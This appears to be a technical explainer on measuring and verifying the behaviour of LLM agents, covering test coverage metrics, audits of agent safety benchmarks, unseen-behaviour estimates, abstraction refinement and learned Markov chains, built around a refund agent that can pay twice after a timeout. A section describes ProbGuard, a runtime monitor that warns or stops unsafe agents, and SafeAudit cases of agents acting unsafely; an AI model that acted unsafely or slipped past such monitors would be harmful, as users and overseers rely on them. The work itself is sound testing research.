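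Successes at different milestones can also have a common cause. Suppose one campaign in twenty has a user who knows how to make the agent succeed at every milestone, and the agent fails in all the others. Tests at two milestones, each with a new user, would each show a 5% success rate. Treating the milestones as independent would give a 0.25% chance of passing both in two attempts, but the true chance is 5%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the limit on each success rate to hold after every possible history. They also assume that the agent cannot skip a milestone or find another route.

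## How can one measure how much of an agent's behaviour a test suite has reached?

A coverage metric measures the share of items on a list, such as tools or lines of code, that a test suite has exercised. Traces and logs show which items the tests reached. The full list is often harder to obtain, and for an agent it may be infinite or depend on a guess.

### Statements, branches and paths

Programmers have long used coverage to measure how much of a program their tests run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that tests produce, so fully covering an "if" requires its condition to be true in one test and false in another. Path coverage is the share of complete routes through the program that tests follow.

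Ten independent "if" statements in a row have 20 branches and 2^10, or 1,024, paths. Two tests, one with every condition true and one with every condition false, cover every branch but only 0.2% of the paths. A loop with no limit makes the number of paths infinite.

The refund agent's original harness could handle a refund call as follows:

1. If the order already has a confirmed refund, block the call and stop.
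2. Send the refund to the payment system.
3. If the reply is "success", record a confirmed refund.
4. Return the reply to the language model.

Suppose a test makes one successful refund and then attempts another. It executes every statement but produces only three of the four decision outcomes, because the reply in step 3 is always "success". A second test, with a refusal followed by a successful retry, produces the fourth. Together the two tests also cover all three paths through a single call.

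Neither test includes a timeout after payment. The code handles that timeout like a refusal, so a double payment follows the same path through the harness as a harmless retry. Code coverage doesn't reveal the fault because it measures only the checks that exist, and the fault is a missing check.

### Coverage and fault detection

Tests can't find a fault in code they never run, but running the code may not be enough to find it. In 2014, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes compared 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs. Among suites with the same number of tests, they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and the ability to detect planted faults. Stricter kinds of coverage didn't predict that ability any better.

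Researchers later adapted the idea to neural networks with neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that become active during testing. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing it produced tests that exposed fewer defects and whose inputs were less natural. *RACC* (2026) reports that such metrics also need too much computation for large language models, and proposes measuring coverage over a model's internal representations instead.

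### Five measures for agents

AgentAssay, the testing framework whose sequential tests came up earlier, also includes five coverage metrics. Bhardwaj defines them as follows:

| Measure | Formula | Source of the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Tools used / tools available | The agent's configuration |
| Path | Distinct paths observed / estimated number of paths | A statistical estimate or a workflow graph |
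| State | 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of distinct states observed | λ, the number of states expected for this kind of agent |
| Boundary | Boundary values tested / boundary values listed | The smallest and largest values each tool accepts |
| Model | Language models tested / models the agent should support | The developer's plans |

The lists of tools and models are short and known. A test suite that uses every tool can still miss much of an agent's behaviour, because an agent that can run its own programs may do thousands of different things through a single tool. Boundary values are clear for a refund amount, but for free text a tester has to choose representative extremes.

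A path here is the sequence of actions and tool names in a run, without the tools' replies. If the agent follows an explicit workflow graph, a program can count the paths up to a chosen length. Otherwise, Bhardwaj estimates the total with the Chao1 formula, which ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area:

d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here d is the number of different paths observed, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose 300 runs of the refund agent follow seven paths, three of them once and two of them twice. The estimated total number of paths is 7 + 9/4 = 9.25, so path coverage is 76%. If the next run follows an eighth path, the estimate rises to 8 + 16/4 = 12 and coverage falls to 67%. The fall makes sense because a new path suggests that others remain undiscovered, but it is awkward for a team with a coverage target.

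*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies similar statistics to machine-learning systems, describes Chao's estimate as a lower bound. Path coverage based on it therefore tends to be too high. The refund agent has infinitely many possible paths, because it can repeat a look-up without limit.

State coverage depends heavily on λ. A suite that reaches λ states scores 63%, but the same suite would score 39% if λ were doubled. Bhardwaj acknowledges a "chicken-and-egg problem", because calculating the metric requires a value for λ that only testing can supply.

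For the refund agent, model checking can supply the total number of reachable states. The search of the original agent's formal model finds ten if it continues past the first bad one. A test suite with no timeout after payment can reach only four of them, in which the refund is either unpaid or paid once with confirmation and the agent is either running or stopped. That is 40% of the total, or 33% by Bhardwaj's formula with λ = 10. The repaired harness has six reachable states, so the same four would be 67% of its total. However, AgentAssay takes its states from traces, which look the same whether a timeout happens before or after payment. A tester would have to add the payment system's records to tell the two apart.

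The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures, the fifth root of their product, so it is zero if any measure is zero. A refund suite with full tool, boundary and model coverage, 76% path coverage and 33% state coverage would score 76% overall even if none of its tests covered the situation in which the agent fails.

Bhardwaj also states the proposition that suites with higher coverage should detect more faults. The published results include costs, response times and the power to detect changed behavior, but no coverage scores, so they don't test the proposition.

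### Full tool coverage without the timeout

One ordinary run can give the refund agent 100% tool coverage, because looking up the order, refunding it successfully and writing to the customer uses all three of its actions. But if the simulated payment system never times out, even another 10,000 runs won't test retries after a timeout.

A similar metric can give full marks to the failure itself. *One Step at a Time* (2026) scores each run by the share of expected tools that the agent called:

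|C ∩ N| / |N|

C is the set of tools called and N is the set expected for the task. Repeated calls count once, and the metric ignores arguments and replies. A run that looks up an order and refunds it twice therefore scores 100%, the same as a run that correctly refunds it once. The paper calls the metric a proxy, not a proof of correct execution. It uses a loose measure because its tasks allow several valid orders of steps.

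Listing each tool's possible replies, as well as the tools themselves, would reveal the gap. A refund call has four possible replies, and the suite above covers only one. But forcing each of the other three once would probably still miss the fault, because the model retries blindly after only 20% of timeouts. Running a branch once reveals more in ordinary code, which usually does the same thing each time.

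### Harness code that depends on the model

The harness is ordinary code, so the older metrics apply to it directly. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how thoroughly developers test the parts that depend on a language model's output. These parts interpret the model's responses, decide whether to allow its tool calls and handle the results.

The study covered ten open-source agents, including OpenClaw and OpenHands. Xiong and colleagues drew candidates from earlier research and required at least 10,000 stars on GitHub, an official release in the previous 18 months and a test suite they could run. They also chose projects with different purposes, written in Python or TypeScript. An analysis program then traced where each model's output went in the code.

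On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of the lines that depend on model output and 41% of the branches. Line coverage ranged from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code. All ten projects heavily use scripted stand-ins for the language model, so the cost of running models doesn't explain the gap. Setting up a realistic situation deep inside a harness takes a lot of work, and Kimi Code's developers had built reusable tools for it.

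To see which decisions the tests missed, the researchers sampled 700 branch conditions at random from this code. Two people independently classified each condition by its purpose, the kind of rule it applied and the kind of value it examined. The tests fully covered only 26% of the conditions, meaning they produced every outcome of each one. They produced some outcomes of another 25% and never reached the remaining 50%.

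| Kind of condition | Fully covered |
|---|---|
| Policy guards | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Tool-action handling | 63 of 165 (38%) |
| Conditions on generated content | 31 of 175 (18%) |
| Error recovery | 9 of 51 (18%) |
| Coordination of the agent's steps | 14 of 98 (14%) |

The rows can overlap because they come from three different classifications. Tool calls follow a fixed format, which makes test values easy to write, while model-generated text has no obvious list of cases. Policy guards did best, but the sample included only 30, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. The error-recovery figure is the most worrying for an agent like the refund agent, whose fault lies in what happens after an error.

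Full coverage wouldn't have revealed the fault in the refund harness either. Its block on repeat refunds is a policy guard, and the two tests described earlier cover both of the guard's outcomes without revealing it.

Xiong and colleagues also planted small faults in the code, a technique called mutation testing. The tests detected 34% of them on average. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran without detecting them. Ranking the ten projects by line coverage gives the same order as ranking them by faults detected, except that one pair of neighbors is swapped. Some of that agreement is automatic, since a test can't detect a fault in code it doesn't run.

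The researchers then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests that follow the formats and sequences the harness requires. It raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by about 26 percentage points on average. It also found 88 previously unknown bugs in recent versions of the agents, of which developers had confirmed 69. In a separate test on 250 past bugs, the researchers gave it the function or class that contained each one. HarnessTester detected 43, compared with two for the best existing test generators, but missed the other 83%. Detecting these bugs also required the right inputs and a check that would fail on the wrong result.

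### Auditing a safety benchmark

Agent safety benchmarks usually list the environments and tools they include. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what such benchmarks leave out. Their system, SafeAudit, first generates new test cases. A language model receives a list of an environment's tools, proposes sequences of calls that a user might plausibly trigger, and identifies a step where each sequence could go wrong. It then turns each of these outlines into specific requests from different kinds of users. The main experiments used 25 outlines with 20 requests each, for a total of 500 cases per environment.

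In one case, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an invoice and use the payment link in that email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a different, forwarded email.

SafeAudit next converts the existing benchmark into rules:

1. A language model writes a rule for each benchmark case, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT", that would prevent the unsafe behavior.
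2. A selection program and a human reviewer reduce these to a small set, with between 7 and 20 rules per environment.
3. SafeAudit adds the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. After each addition, it reruns the generated cases that are still unsafe and removes any that an automated judge now considers safe.

The uncovered rate is the number of cases left at the end divided by the number generated. Chen and colleagues audited four environments from each of three benchmarks and report that more than 20% of cases remained unsafe. Their results average 31% across all 12 environments and three language models. The 36 combinations of environment and model ranged from 5.6% to 78%, and 17 were below 20%, including all 12 from the AgentHarm benchmark.

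The headline figure of a fifth is the share of SafeAudit's generated cases that the benchmarks miss, not the share of all unsafe behavior. SafeAudit's instructions were to "maximize rule resistance" by discarding failures that simple rules could block, and this selection affects the rate. If 100 of 500 cases remain unsafe, the rate is 20%. Adding 500 easy cases that the rules handle would halve it, although the benchmark and the agent's weaknesses would be the same. Several of the cases that remain unsafe may also share one weakness, since each outline produces 20 requests.

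The rate also depends on the language model. On one set of utility tools, it was 78% for GPT-4o-mini and 30% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A case can remain unsafe because the benchmark contains no similar case, or because the model did not follow a relevant rule.

Other features of the procedure lower the rate. A case leaves the pool the first time the judge labels it safe, whether because of a rule, chance or a judging error. If an agent behaved unsafely in 90% of runs of a case and the rules had no effect, the case would stay in the pool through 12 rounds only 28% of the time. The main judge was 91.5% accurate on a test of agent behavior. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4.1, SafeAudit's rate fell from 56% to 46% for email tasks but rose from 38% to 44% for banking tasks.

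The models in the main experiment were already old when the study appeared, and the five stronger models tested on one benchmark also belong to earlier generations. Among those five, GPT-5 had the lowest rates, between 6.6% and 13.4%, and Qwen3-32B the highest, between 27.8% and 46.4%. The audit still shows that the benchmarks' rules left specific failures unaddressed in the agents tested, and developers can investigate each remaining case.

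In two environments, the uncovered rate rose with the number of generated cases and then leveled off. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that testing was approaching broader coverage. However, any such rate levels off once there are enough cases to estimate it well, even if every new case reveals a different weakness. How often new kinds of behavior still appear is a better sign of how much remains undiscovered.

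### The probability of seeing something new

The Good–Turing estimate uses this idea. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If f₁ kinds of behavior have each occurred exactly once in n runs, the estimated probability that the next run shows a kind not yet seen is

f₁ / n

The 300 runs of the refund agent from the path example fall into nine kinds if the tester also distinguishes the replies to refund calls:

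| Behavior | Runs |
|---|---|
| Look-up, successful refund, message | 236 |
| Look-up, message | 52 |
| Look-up, refused refund, message | 4 |
| Two look-ups, successful refund, message | 2 |
| Successful refund, message | 2 |
| Message only | 1 |
| Look-up, refused refund, look-up, message | 1 |
| Look-up, timeout without payment, message | 1 |
| Look-up, timeout without payment, look-up, successful refund, message | 1 |

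Four kinds occur only once, so the estimate is 4/300, or 1.3%. About one in every 75 further runs should show a kind that isn't in the table, such as a timeout after payment.

The reasoning behind the formula is short. Let pᵢ be the probability of behavior i. The average value of f₁/n over many repetitions of the test is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

Each term is the probability that one particular run shows behavior i and none of the other n − 1 runs does. The sum is therefore the average chance that a run shows a new behavior after n − 1 other runs. The tester doesn't need to know how many behaviors exist or how likely each one is.

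If no run has failed, any failure would be a new kind of behavior. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the Good–Turing estimate is then also an upper bound on the chance that the next test fails. For the refund agent, this bound is 1.3%, which is looser than the 0.99% that the rule of three gives after 300 clean runs. The Good–Turing bound also has no confidence level.

Adding a confidence level makes it much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the estimate is within

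1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / n)

of the true value. With 300 runs and 95% confidence, that is 30 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 257,000 runs. The guarantee has to hold for every possible mixture of behaviors, so the usual error may be smaller, but *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) also warns that the estimate's variance is extremely high. In the refund example, everything depends on a count of four.

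The rule of three is better for failures the tester can define in advance. Good–Turing is more useful for surprises, including kinds of failure nobody has thought to check for.

The estimate depends on which runs the tester counts as the same. If the tester ignores the replies, three paths occur once and the estimate falls to 1%. If every difference in wording counts, all 300 runs are unique and the estimate rises to 100%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem, where counting paraphrases as different items makes the unseen share look larger.

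### Species of program behavior

Software testers use these methods in fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes and security flaws. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compared this to an ecologist's survey of a rainforest, with each input as an animal and each kind of program behavior as a species. A tester can estimate the chance of finding a new kind of behavior, or how much longer it would take to find 10% more.

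Böhme tested the approach on six programs with the fuzzer AFL, using 8.2 months of running time in total. The estimates had fairly low bias and improved as the number of inputs grew. This was encouraging because the approach assumes independent samples, whereas AFL bases new inputs on earlier ones that produced interesting results.

Agent testers can't afford as many runs as fuzzing uses. In Böhme's example, a client wants the chance of finding a vulnerability with the next input to be below one in 100 million. A nonzero Good–Turing estimate that low needs at least 100 million runs. Google's fuzzing service was already generating about 10 trillion inputs a day, but 100 million agent runs would cost $15 million at 15 cents each, the average cost that Barres and colleagues gave for one model.

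Estimating the number of unseen behaviours is harder than estimating their total probability. A thousand unseen behaviours could have the same total probability as a million, and a small sample would look almost the same in either case. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) question whether such estimates are reliable for real programs. The estimates assume that inputs are independent and that the unexplored parts of a program are about as complex as the explored ones.

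Liyanage and colleagues proposed two ways to check the estimators. The first is to apply them to large artificial programs whose reachable parts are known. The second is to group the same fuzzing data into different time intervals, such as 15 and 60 minutes, and see whether the estimates agree. Similar checks would make sense for AgentAssay's path coverage, which uses an estimator from the same family. For example, a tester could group the refund agent's runs in tens and then in thirties, and compare the estimated number of paths.

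### Using coverage without an accepted standard

In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write that "no widely accepted adequacy standard exists for agent testing". Developers rely on their own judgment, for example by testing unusual cases, examining a sample of traces, grouping similar user requests or setting an acceptable failure rate. Huo and colleagues expect better metrics to cover patterns of tool use, memory and changes to the environment, and to allow for an agent behaving differently each time.

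Some new proposals measure coverage against written instructions. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures how many of the requirements in a prompt a test suite checks. *Skill Coverage* (2026) does something similar for the constraints in an agent's skills, and counts a constraint as covered whether the agent obeys or breaks it. These requirements and constraints can be counted, but the total leaves out anything the person writing the instructions forgot to include. If the refund agent's instructions don't mention timeouts, neither metric would show that the tests lack one.

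Nobody has yet shown that a particular coverage score predicts how many failures an agent will have in use. Until someone does, a minimum score of, say, 80% would be arbitrary, and it could encourage developers to add trivial tests that call each untested tool once.

The list of items the tests missed is more useful than the percentage. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) notes that an overall score for tests written by language models doesn't identify which behaviors remain unchecked. A program can compile the list from stored traces without running the agent again. Bhardwaj uses the lowest of AgentAssay's five measures to choose what to test next, and sends an agent with low coverage to a person for review even if it passed its tests. Coverage can also show that a suite is out of date, for instance when a developer adds a tool and no test uses it.

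For the refund agent, a tester could make a grid of the four refund replies and the three actions the model might request next. The 300 runs in the table fill five of the grid's 12 cells. All three cells for a timeout after payment are empty, so the tester knows to force that reply and run the model repeatedly. The other four empty cells are harder to interpret. One of them is a second refund request straight after a success, which the model might make very rarely or never.

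## How can an agent's unbounded history be reduced to a finite set of states?

The refund agent's grid of replies and actions has only 12 cells because it leaves out everything else in a run, such as what the customer wrote and how many look-ups came before. But a language model chooses each action based on all the text in its context, so the complete history is part of the agent's state.

Model checking reduces work mainly by merging runs that reach the same state. This fails when an agent's state is its full history, because two runs are then in the same state only if their logs match to the last token. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs can diverge within the first few tokens. Once two logs differ, nothing added later can make them the same. The limit on a model's context makes the number of possible logs finite, but still far too large to check them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000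 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible logs of 1,000 tokens.

The earlier search of the refund agent could ignore the log because it assumed the language model could take any action at any point. But the log affects what is likely to happen next, so anyone calculating the probability of failure has to decide which parts of the history to keep.

### Abstraction as a function

A state abstraction is a function

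h: H → S

where H is the set of detailed states, each consisting of a history and the contents of the databases, and S is a finite set of abstract states. If h gives two detailed states the same value, the analysis treats them as one.

A common way to define h is to list yes-or-no questions, called predicates, about the detailed state. The answers together form the abstract state, so n predicates give at most 2^n abstract states. Ten predicates give at most 1,024, however long the history gets.

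The abstraction has to keep enough detail to express the property. If one abstract state contained histories both with and without a double refund, the checker couldn't classify that state as good or bad. The abstraction function also has to read the right records. The refund agent's two kinds of timeout leave identical logs, so no function that reads only the log can separate them.

### Keeping every possible transition

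Once h is fixed, the safe rule for adding transitions to the abstract model is to include one from abstract state a to abstract state b whenever at least one detailed state in a can lead to at least one in b. The resulting model is an over-approximation, meaning it allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more.

A safety proof about such a model also holds for the real system. If we replace each detailed state in a real run with its abstract state, every step is a transition in the abstract model, by the rule above. So if a real run could reach a bad state, an abstract run could too, and when the search finds no bad abstract state, no real run can reach a bad state.

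A counterexample doesn't carry over in the same way, because an abstract run can combine steps in a way that no real run can. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke et al., 2000) illustrates this with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose an abstraction merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". Green leads to yellow, so "go" has a transition to itself, and the abstract light can stay on "go" forever. The checker returns this run as a counterexample to the property that the light always turns red again, but the counterexample is called spurious because the real light has no such run.

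The guarantee covers only properties that must hold in every run. An abstract run that ends with a refund doesn't show that a real customer can get one, since the run may be spurious.

### Refining an abstraction with counterexamples

Clarke and colleagues used spurious counterexamples to find out which details an abstraction should have kept. Their procedure goes as follows:

1. Start with a coarse abstraction, for example one based on the conditions in the program's code.
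2. Run the model checker on the abstract model. If the property holds, stop, because it also holds for the real system.
3. Otherwise, replay the counterexample in the detailed system. Begin with all the initial states in its first abstract state. At each step, work out which detailed states in the next abstract state can follow. If any remain at the end, the counterexample is real, so report it and stop.
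4. If none remain at some step, the counterexample is spurious. The last abstract state that the replay reached contains some detailed states where the replay got stuck and others that could have continued but that the replay never reached. Split the abstract state to separate these two groups, then return to step 2.

In one example, Clarke and colleagues divide 12 detailed states into four groups of three. The abstract model has a path through all four groups. Replaying that path on the detailed states reaches all three states in each of the first two groups but only state 9 in the third, and state 9 leads to no other state. The abstract path exists because state 7, also in the third group, leads to the fourth. No run reaches state 7, so separating it from state 9 removes the path.

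The refund agent gives an example of such a split. For the harness that checks the payment system before it pays, a model can treat the check and the payment as separate steps. A detailed state records the number of payments (none, one, or at least two), whether the harness has just cleared a refund, and whether the agent is still running. If a flag for a second payment replaces the number of payments, "unpaid" and "paid once" become the same state. The model can then no longer distinguish a first refund from a second, or a timeout without payment from a timeout after payment.

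Four abstract states remain: deciding, cleared, stopped and paid twice. "Deciding" can lead to "cleared", because the harness clears a refund when nothing has been paid. "Cleared" can lead to "paid twice", because a cleared refund is a second payment if one has already been made. Each transition is correct for some detailed state, but together they give a counterexample in which a single refund call pays the customer twice.

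The replay starts with an unpaid order and reaches a cleared refund on that unpaid order, but it cannot continue because the next payment would be only the first. It could continue only from a detailed state with a cleared refund on an order already paid once, which this harness never allows. The procedure therefore restores the payment record for the "cleared" state, splitting it in two. The next search reaches only "deciding", "cleared and unpaid" and "stopped", which completes the proof. A model that kept the payment record everywhere would have five reachable states, but the record matters only between the check and the payment.

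With the original harness, which approves any refund unless an earlier one was confirmed, the same procedure makes two splits. The third counterexample, the familiar double payment after a timeout, also occurs on replay.

The procedure always ends if the number of detailed states is finite, because each split adds an abstract state and every abstract state must contain at least one detailed state. Finding the split that adds the fewest abstract states is computationally intractable in general, so Clarke and colleagues used a faster method that gives good but not always optimal splits. They tried the procedure on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements) and 10,000 lines of code, which two other versions of the model checker could not handle. It found a subtle error after three refinements.

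Step 3 is difficult to apply to an agent because a program has to work out which detailed states can follow. It can do this for the harness and for tools whose possible replies someone has listed. But a language model that samples its tokens at random gives some probability to most continuations, so almost any choice would survive the replay. Refinement can therefore remove counterexamples that the harness and tools make impossible, but not those that depend on the model doing something possible but very unlikely.

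Requirements about probabilities need a different kind of counterexample. Suppose the double-refund rate must stay below 0.05%, and the agent can cause double refunds in ten ways, each with a probability of 0.01%. The agent breaks the requirement, but no single run proves it. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) therefore uses a small Markov decision process as the counterexample instead of a single run. The refinement procedure then checks whether the original system can behave that way.

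### Chains learned from traces

Another way to get a finite model is to learn it from recorded runs. A program assigns an abstract state to each step of each trace, counts the transitions and divides:

P(s′ | s) = n(s, s′) / n(s)

Here n(s, s′) is the number of observed transitions from s to s′, and n(s) is the number of observed transitions out of s. The result is a Markov chain, which a probabilistic model checker can search completely. But a transition that never occurred in the traces gets a probability of zero, so the chain isn't an over-approximation of the agent.

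The 300 runs from the earlier coverage example contain 248 refund calls: 241 successes, five refusals, two timeouts without payment and no timeouts after payment. A chain learned from these runs so has no path to a double refund. Model checking would give a failure probability of exactly zero, although 300 runs without a failure only bound the failure rate at about 1%.

Smoothing avoids the zeros by adding a small number, often one, to the count of every transition that someone considers possible. With four possible replies, a timeout after payment gets a probability of 1/252, or 0.4%. There are no data on what the model does after a timeout, so each of its three actions gets one-third. The estimated chance that a refund call leads to a double payment is about 0.13%, which happens to be close to the true rate. With one-tenth as many runs and a similar mix of replies, the estimate would be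 about 1%. The estimate for an unseen branch depends on the sample size and the number of listed options, and contains no information about the agent.

A tester can keep the transition and give its probability a range instead of guessing a single value. None of 248 calls timed out after payment, so the rate of such timeouts is below 1.2% at 95% confidence. If nothing is known about how the model reacts to such a timeout, the chance of a double refund could be from zero to about 1.2%.

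*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) combines learning from traces with the idea of refinement. It builds a decision tree of predicates, such as whether the agent has written any files yet, and each leaf is an abstract state. At each split, it chooses the predicate that gives the most information about which tool the agent will call next. It then learns a Markov decision process in which the actions are tools. It uses no smoothing, so the model omits any transition that was not observed in the traces.

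Choosing predicates by how well they predict the next tool call can miss distinctions that matter for safety. Whether money moved before a timeout determines whether a retry is harmful, but the refund agent's model sees the same error message in both cases. Once the tree has separated timeouts from other replies, splitting them by whether money moved doesn't improve its prediction of the next call, even if the developer includes the payment records in the data.

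"Spurious" also has a weaker meaning in this system. A counterexample counts as spurious if no recorded trace supports it, whereas the original procedure requires it to be impossible. A double refund that could happen but hasn't yet would therefore count as spurious. Koohestani and colleagues say that a successful check covers the observed traces and guarantees nothing about unobserved behavior. They have not yet implemented the refinement loop. In a trial with 1,000 normal and 1,000 altered traces from a file-handling agent, the prototype detected runs with an unusual length or balance of reading and writing. It also raised many false alarms about the balance, which they attribute to overly broad abstract states.

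### When two histories share a state

More traces can fill in missing transitions, but they can't correct an abstraction that merges histories after which the model behaves differently.

Suppose one customer in ten is insistent. After a timeout that followed payment, the refund agent's model retries blindly 92% of the time if the customer is insistent and 12% of the time otherwise. The average is

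0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.2

which is the usual 20%. An abstraction that records payments but not the customer's tone puts both histories in the same state. With unlimited traces, the learned chain gives a retry probability of 20% for everyone. The overall failure rate is still correct at 0.1%, but the rate is really 0.46% for insistent customers and 0.06% for the rest.

Checking the overall failure rate would not reveal the problem. If failure is one of the chain's final states, a chain fitted to complete runs by plain counting always reproduces the share of those runs that failed, however crude its states are. This is because every run that enters an intermediate state also leaves it.

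The error appears when someone uses the chain to predict the effect of a change. Suppose the developer adds a warning that blocks the first retry but lets the same call through if the model repeats it. A double refund now requires two blind retries in a row. If the warning doesn't affect the model's habits, the chain gives a chance of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, after each timeout that follows payment. The true chance is

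0.1 × 0.92² + 0.9 × 0.12² = 0.098

because a model that has retried once is probably dealing with an insistent customer. The predicted failure rate is one run in 5,000, but the actual rate is about one in 2,050. Adding the customer's tone to the abstract state would remove the error, if the developer knew that tone mattered.

### Predicates chosen by an expert

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses a learned chain to predict trouble while an agent is running. An expert chooses the predicates that define the states and decides which transitions between states make sense. For a household robot that must not leave a stove unattended for too long, the predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. The program counts the transitions in recorded runs and adds one to the count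 for each transition the expert allows. In one learned chain, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of its 184 moves (16.85%) from the state where it was in the kitchen and the stove was off.

At each step, the monitor finds the current abstract state and looks up the probability that the run will stay safe from there. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

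Without the monitor, a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.63% of tasks and completed 59.38%. Warnings at a safety threshold of 0.9 reduced unsafe behavior to 14.07% and completion to 47.74%. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behavior to 2.60% and completion to 10.42%.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the monitor on a driving system that doesn't use a language model. The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms in safe runs. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds ahead, came at a threshold of 0.7, which also caused a false alarm in every safe run.

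Each chain was trained on 30 traces, far fewer than the paper's own statistical analysis requires. Estimating the probability of staying safe to within 0.1 at 95% confidence would take between 530 and 100,000 traces for the household chains. The same guarantee is impractical for driving because the car stays in one abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, so transitions between states are extremely rare. A weaker guarantee, which covers only the property being monitored and assumes that unobserved transitions are impossible, needs between 185 and 1,016 traces.

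The formula for statistical model checking also gives the lower figure for estimating a single probability directly at this precision (ln 40 / 0.02 = 184.4). Learning a chain therefore doesn't reduce the data needed for a guarantee about the overall failure rate. Its advantage is a risk estimate at every step of a run. An error of 0.1 is acceptable when 40% of runs are unsafe, but it is a hundred times the refund agent's failure rate.

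These guarantees assume that the abstraction is adequate. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that a missing predicate could make behavior depend on more than the current state, and that their bounds don't cover the resulting error. In use, this error would appear as warnings during safe runs or as no warning before a violation. The expert's list of allowed transitions could also introduce error, because smoothing leaves the probability of a forbidden transition at zero. An expert who believed that a timeout never moves money would forbid the transition that leads to the double refund. The published algorithm also takes its states from the traces, so smoothing can add a missing transition but not a state that no run has visited.

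### Testing whether a chain fits

A Markov chain that depends on the right abstraction should come with a test of that abstraction. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) proposes two such tests as part of a program that turns traces into a Markov chain. Its opening example is a refund agent that succeeds on 72% of benchmark tasks. The agent's developers want to know, without rerunning the benchmark, how it would do with a higher step limit or with an extra search tool to fall back on.

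The developer chooses how to describe each step, for instance by the type of tool, whether the call is a retry and any error code. A clustering program then groups similar steps, and each group becomes a state. Two more states represent final success and failure. The program estimates the transition probabilities by counting the transitions between states and adding one to each count.

One test compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number the chain predicts. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The other asks whether the previous state helps to predict the next one when the current state is already known. It compares the chain with a second-order chain, whose transition probabilities depend on the last two states, by calculating

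Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the two chains give to the traces, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of adjustable probabilities. This is a difference in the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes complexity. The ordinary chain passes if Δ is positive. The program accepts a chain only if it passes both tests.

The second test was needed because the first missed dependence on earlier states. Tran-Truong and Le generated 15 sets of traces in which the next state depended on the last two. The comparison of step counts rejected none of them, while the information criterion rejected all 15. The program also correctly accepted all 30 sets of traces from an ordinary Markov chain.

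For the main validation, Tran-Truong and Le fitted Markov chains to 200 traces from each of seven simulated agents and compared the predictions with another 200 traces from each. The predicted chance of success within a given number of steps was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. But the simulated agents were Markov chains with some noise added, so the experiment shows that the program can recover a chain when one exists. Tran-Truong and Le acknowledge that this is no evidence that real agents behave like Markov chains, and they have not yet applied the method to recorded runs from real benchmarks.

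Even a chain that passes both tests can have imprecise estimates of its transition probabilities. In sets of traces modeled on seven agent frameworks, the typical 95% interval was about 11 percentage points wide, and the widest was 34.

Both tests would also miss the effect of the customer's insistence. In the original refund agent, the customer's tone affects only the retry, and the state before the retry is the same for everyone, so a second-order chain predicts no better than an ordinary one. The information criterion also has little power in rare branches. An ordinary chain with five intermediate states and two final ones has 30 adjustable probabilities, and the second-order version has about 150. The criterion favors the second-order chain only if it raises the log-probability of the traces by more than 120, and the one or two timeouts after payment expected in 300 runs can't contribute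 nearly that much.

Tran-Truong and Le offer a check for such hidden differences. They prove that if repeated attempts share an unseen condition, such as the difficulty of the task, the chance that all k succeed is at least the average success rate raised to the power k. The two are equal only if the condition makes no difference, so a large gap between the observed and predicted pass^k suggests that the chain has merged unlike cases. The same inequality explains why two blind retries were more likely than the chain predicted. To apply the check there, a tester would have to restart the agent several times from the same history, and ordinary traces don't include such restarts.

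### Categories chosen by a language model

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model choose the abstraction, then uses a learning algorithm to recover some of the history that the categories omit.

The language model reads all the traces and proposes categories for the agent's actions and their results. It merges categories that mean the same thing, then goes through the traces again and labels each step with an action and a result. An algorithm called Alergia arranges the labeled traces in a tree, where traces share a branch until their labels differ. Alergia then merges points in the tree if what happens after them looks statistically similar.

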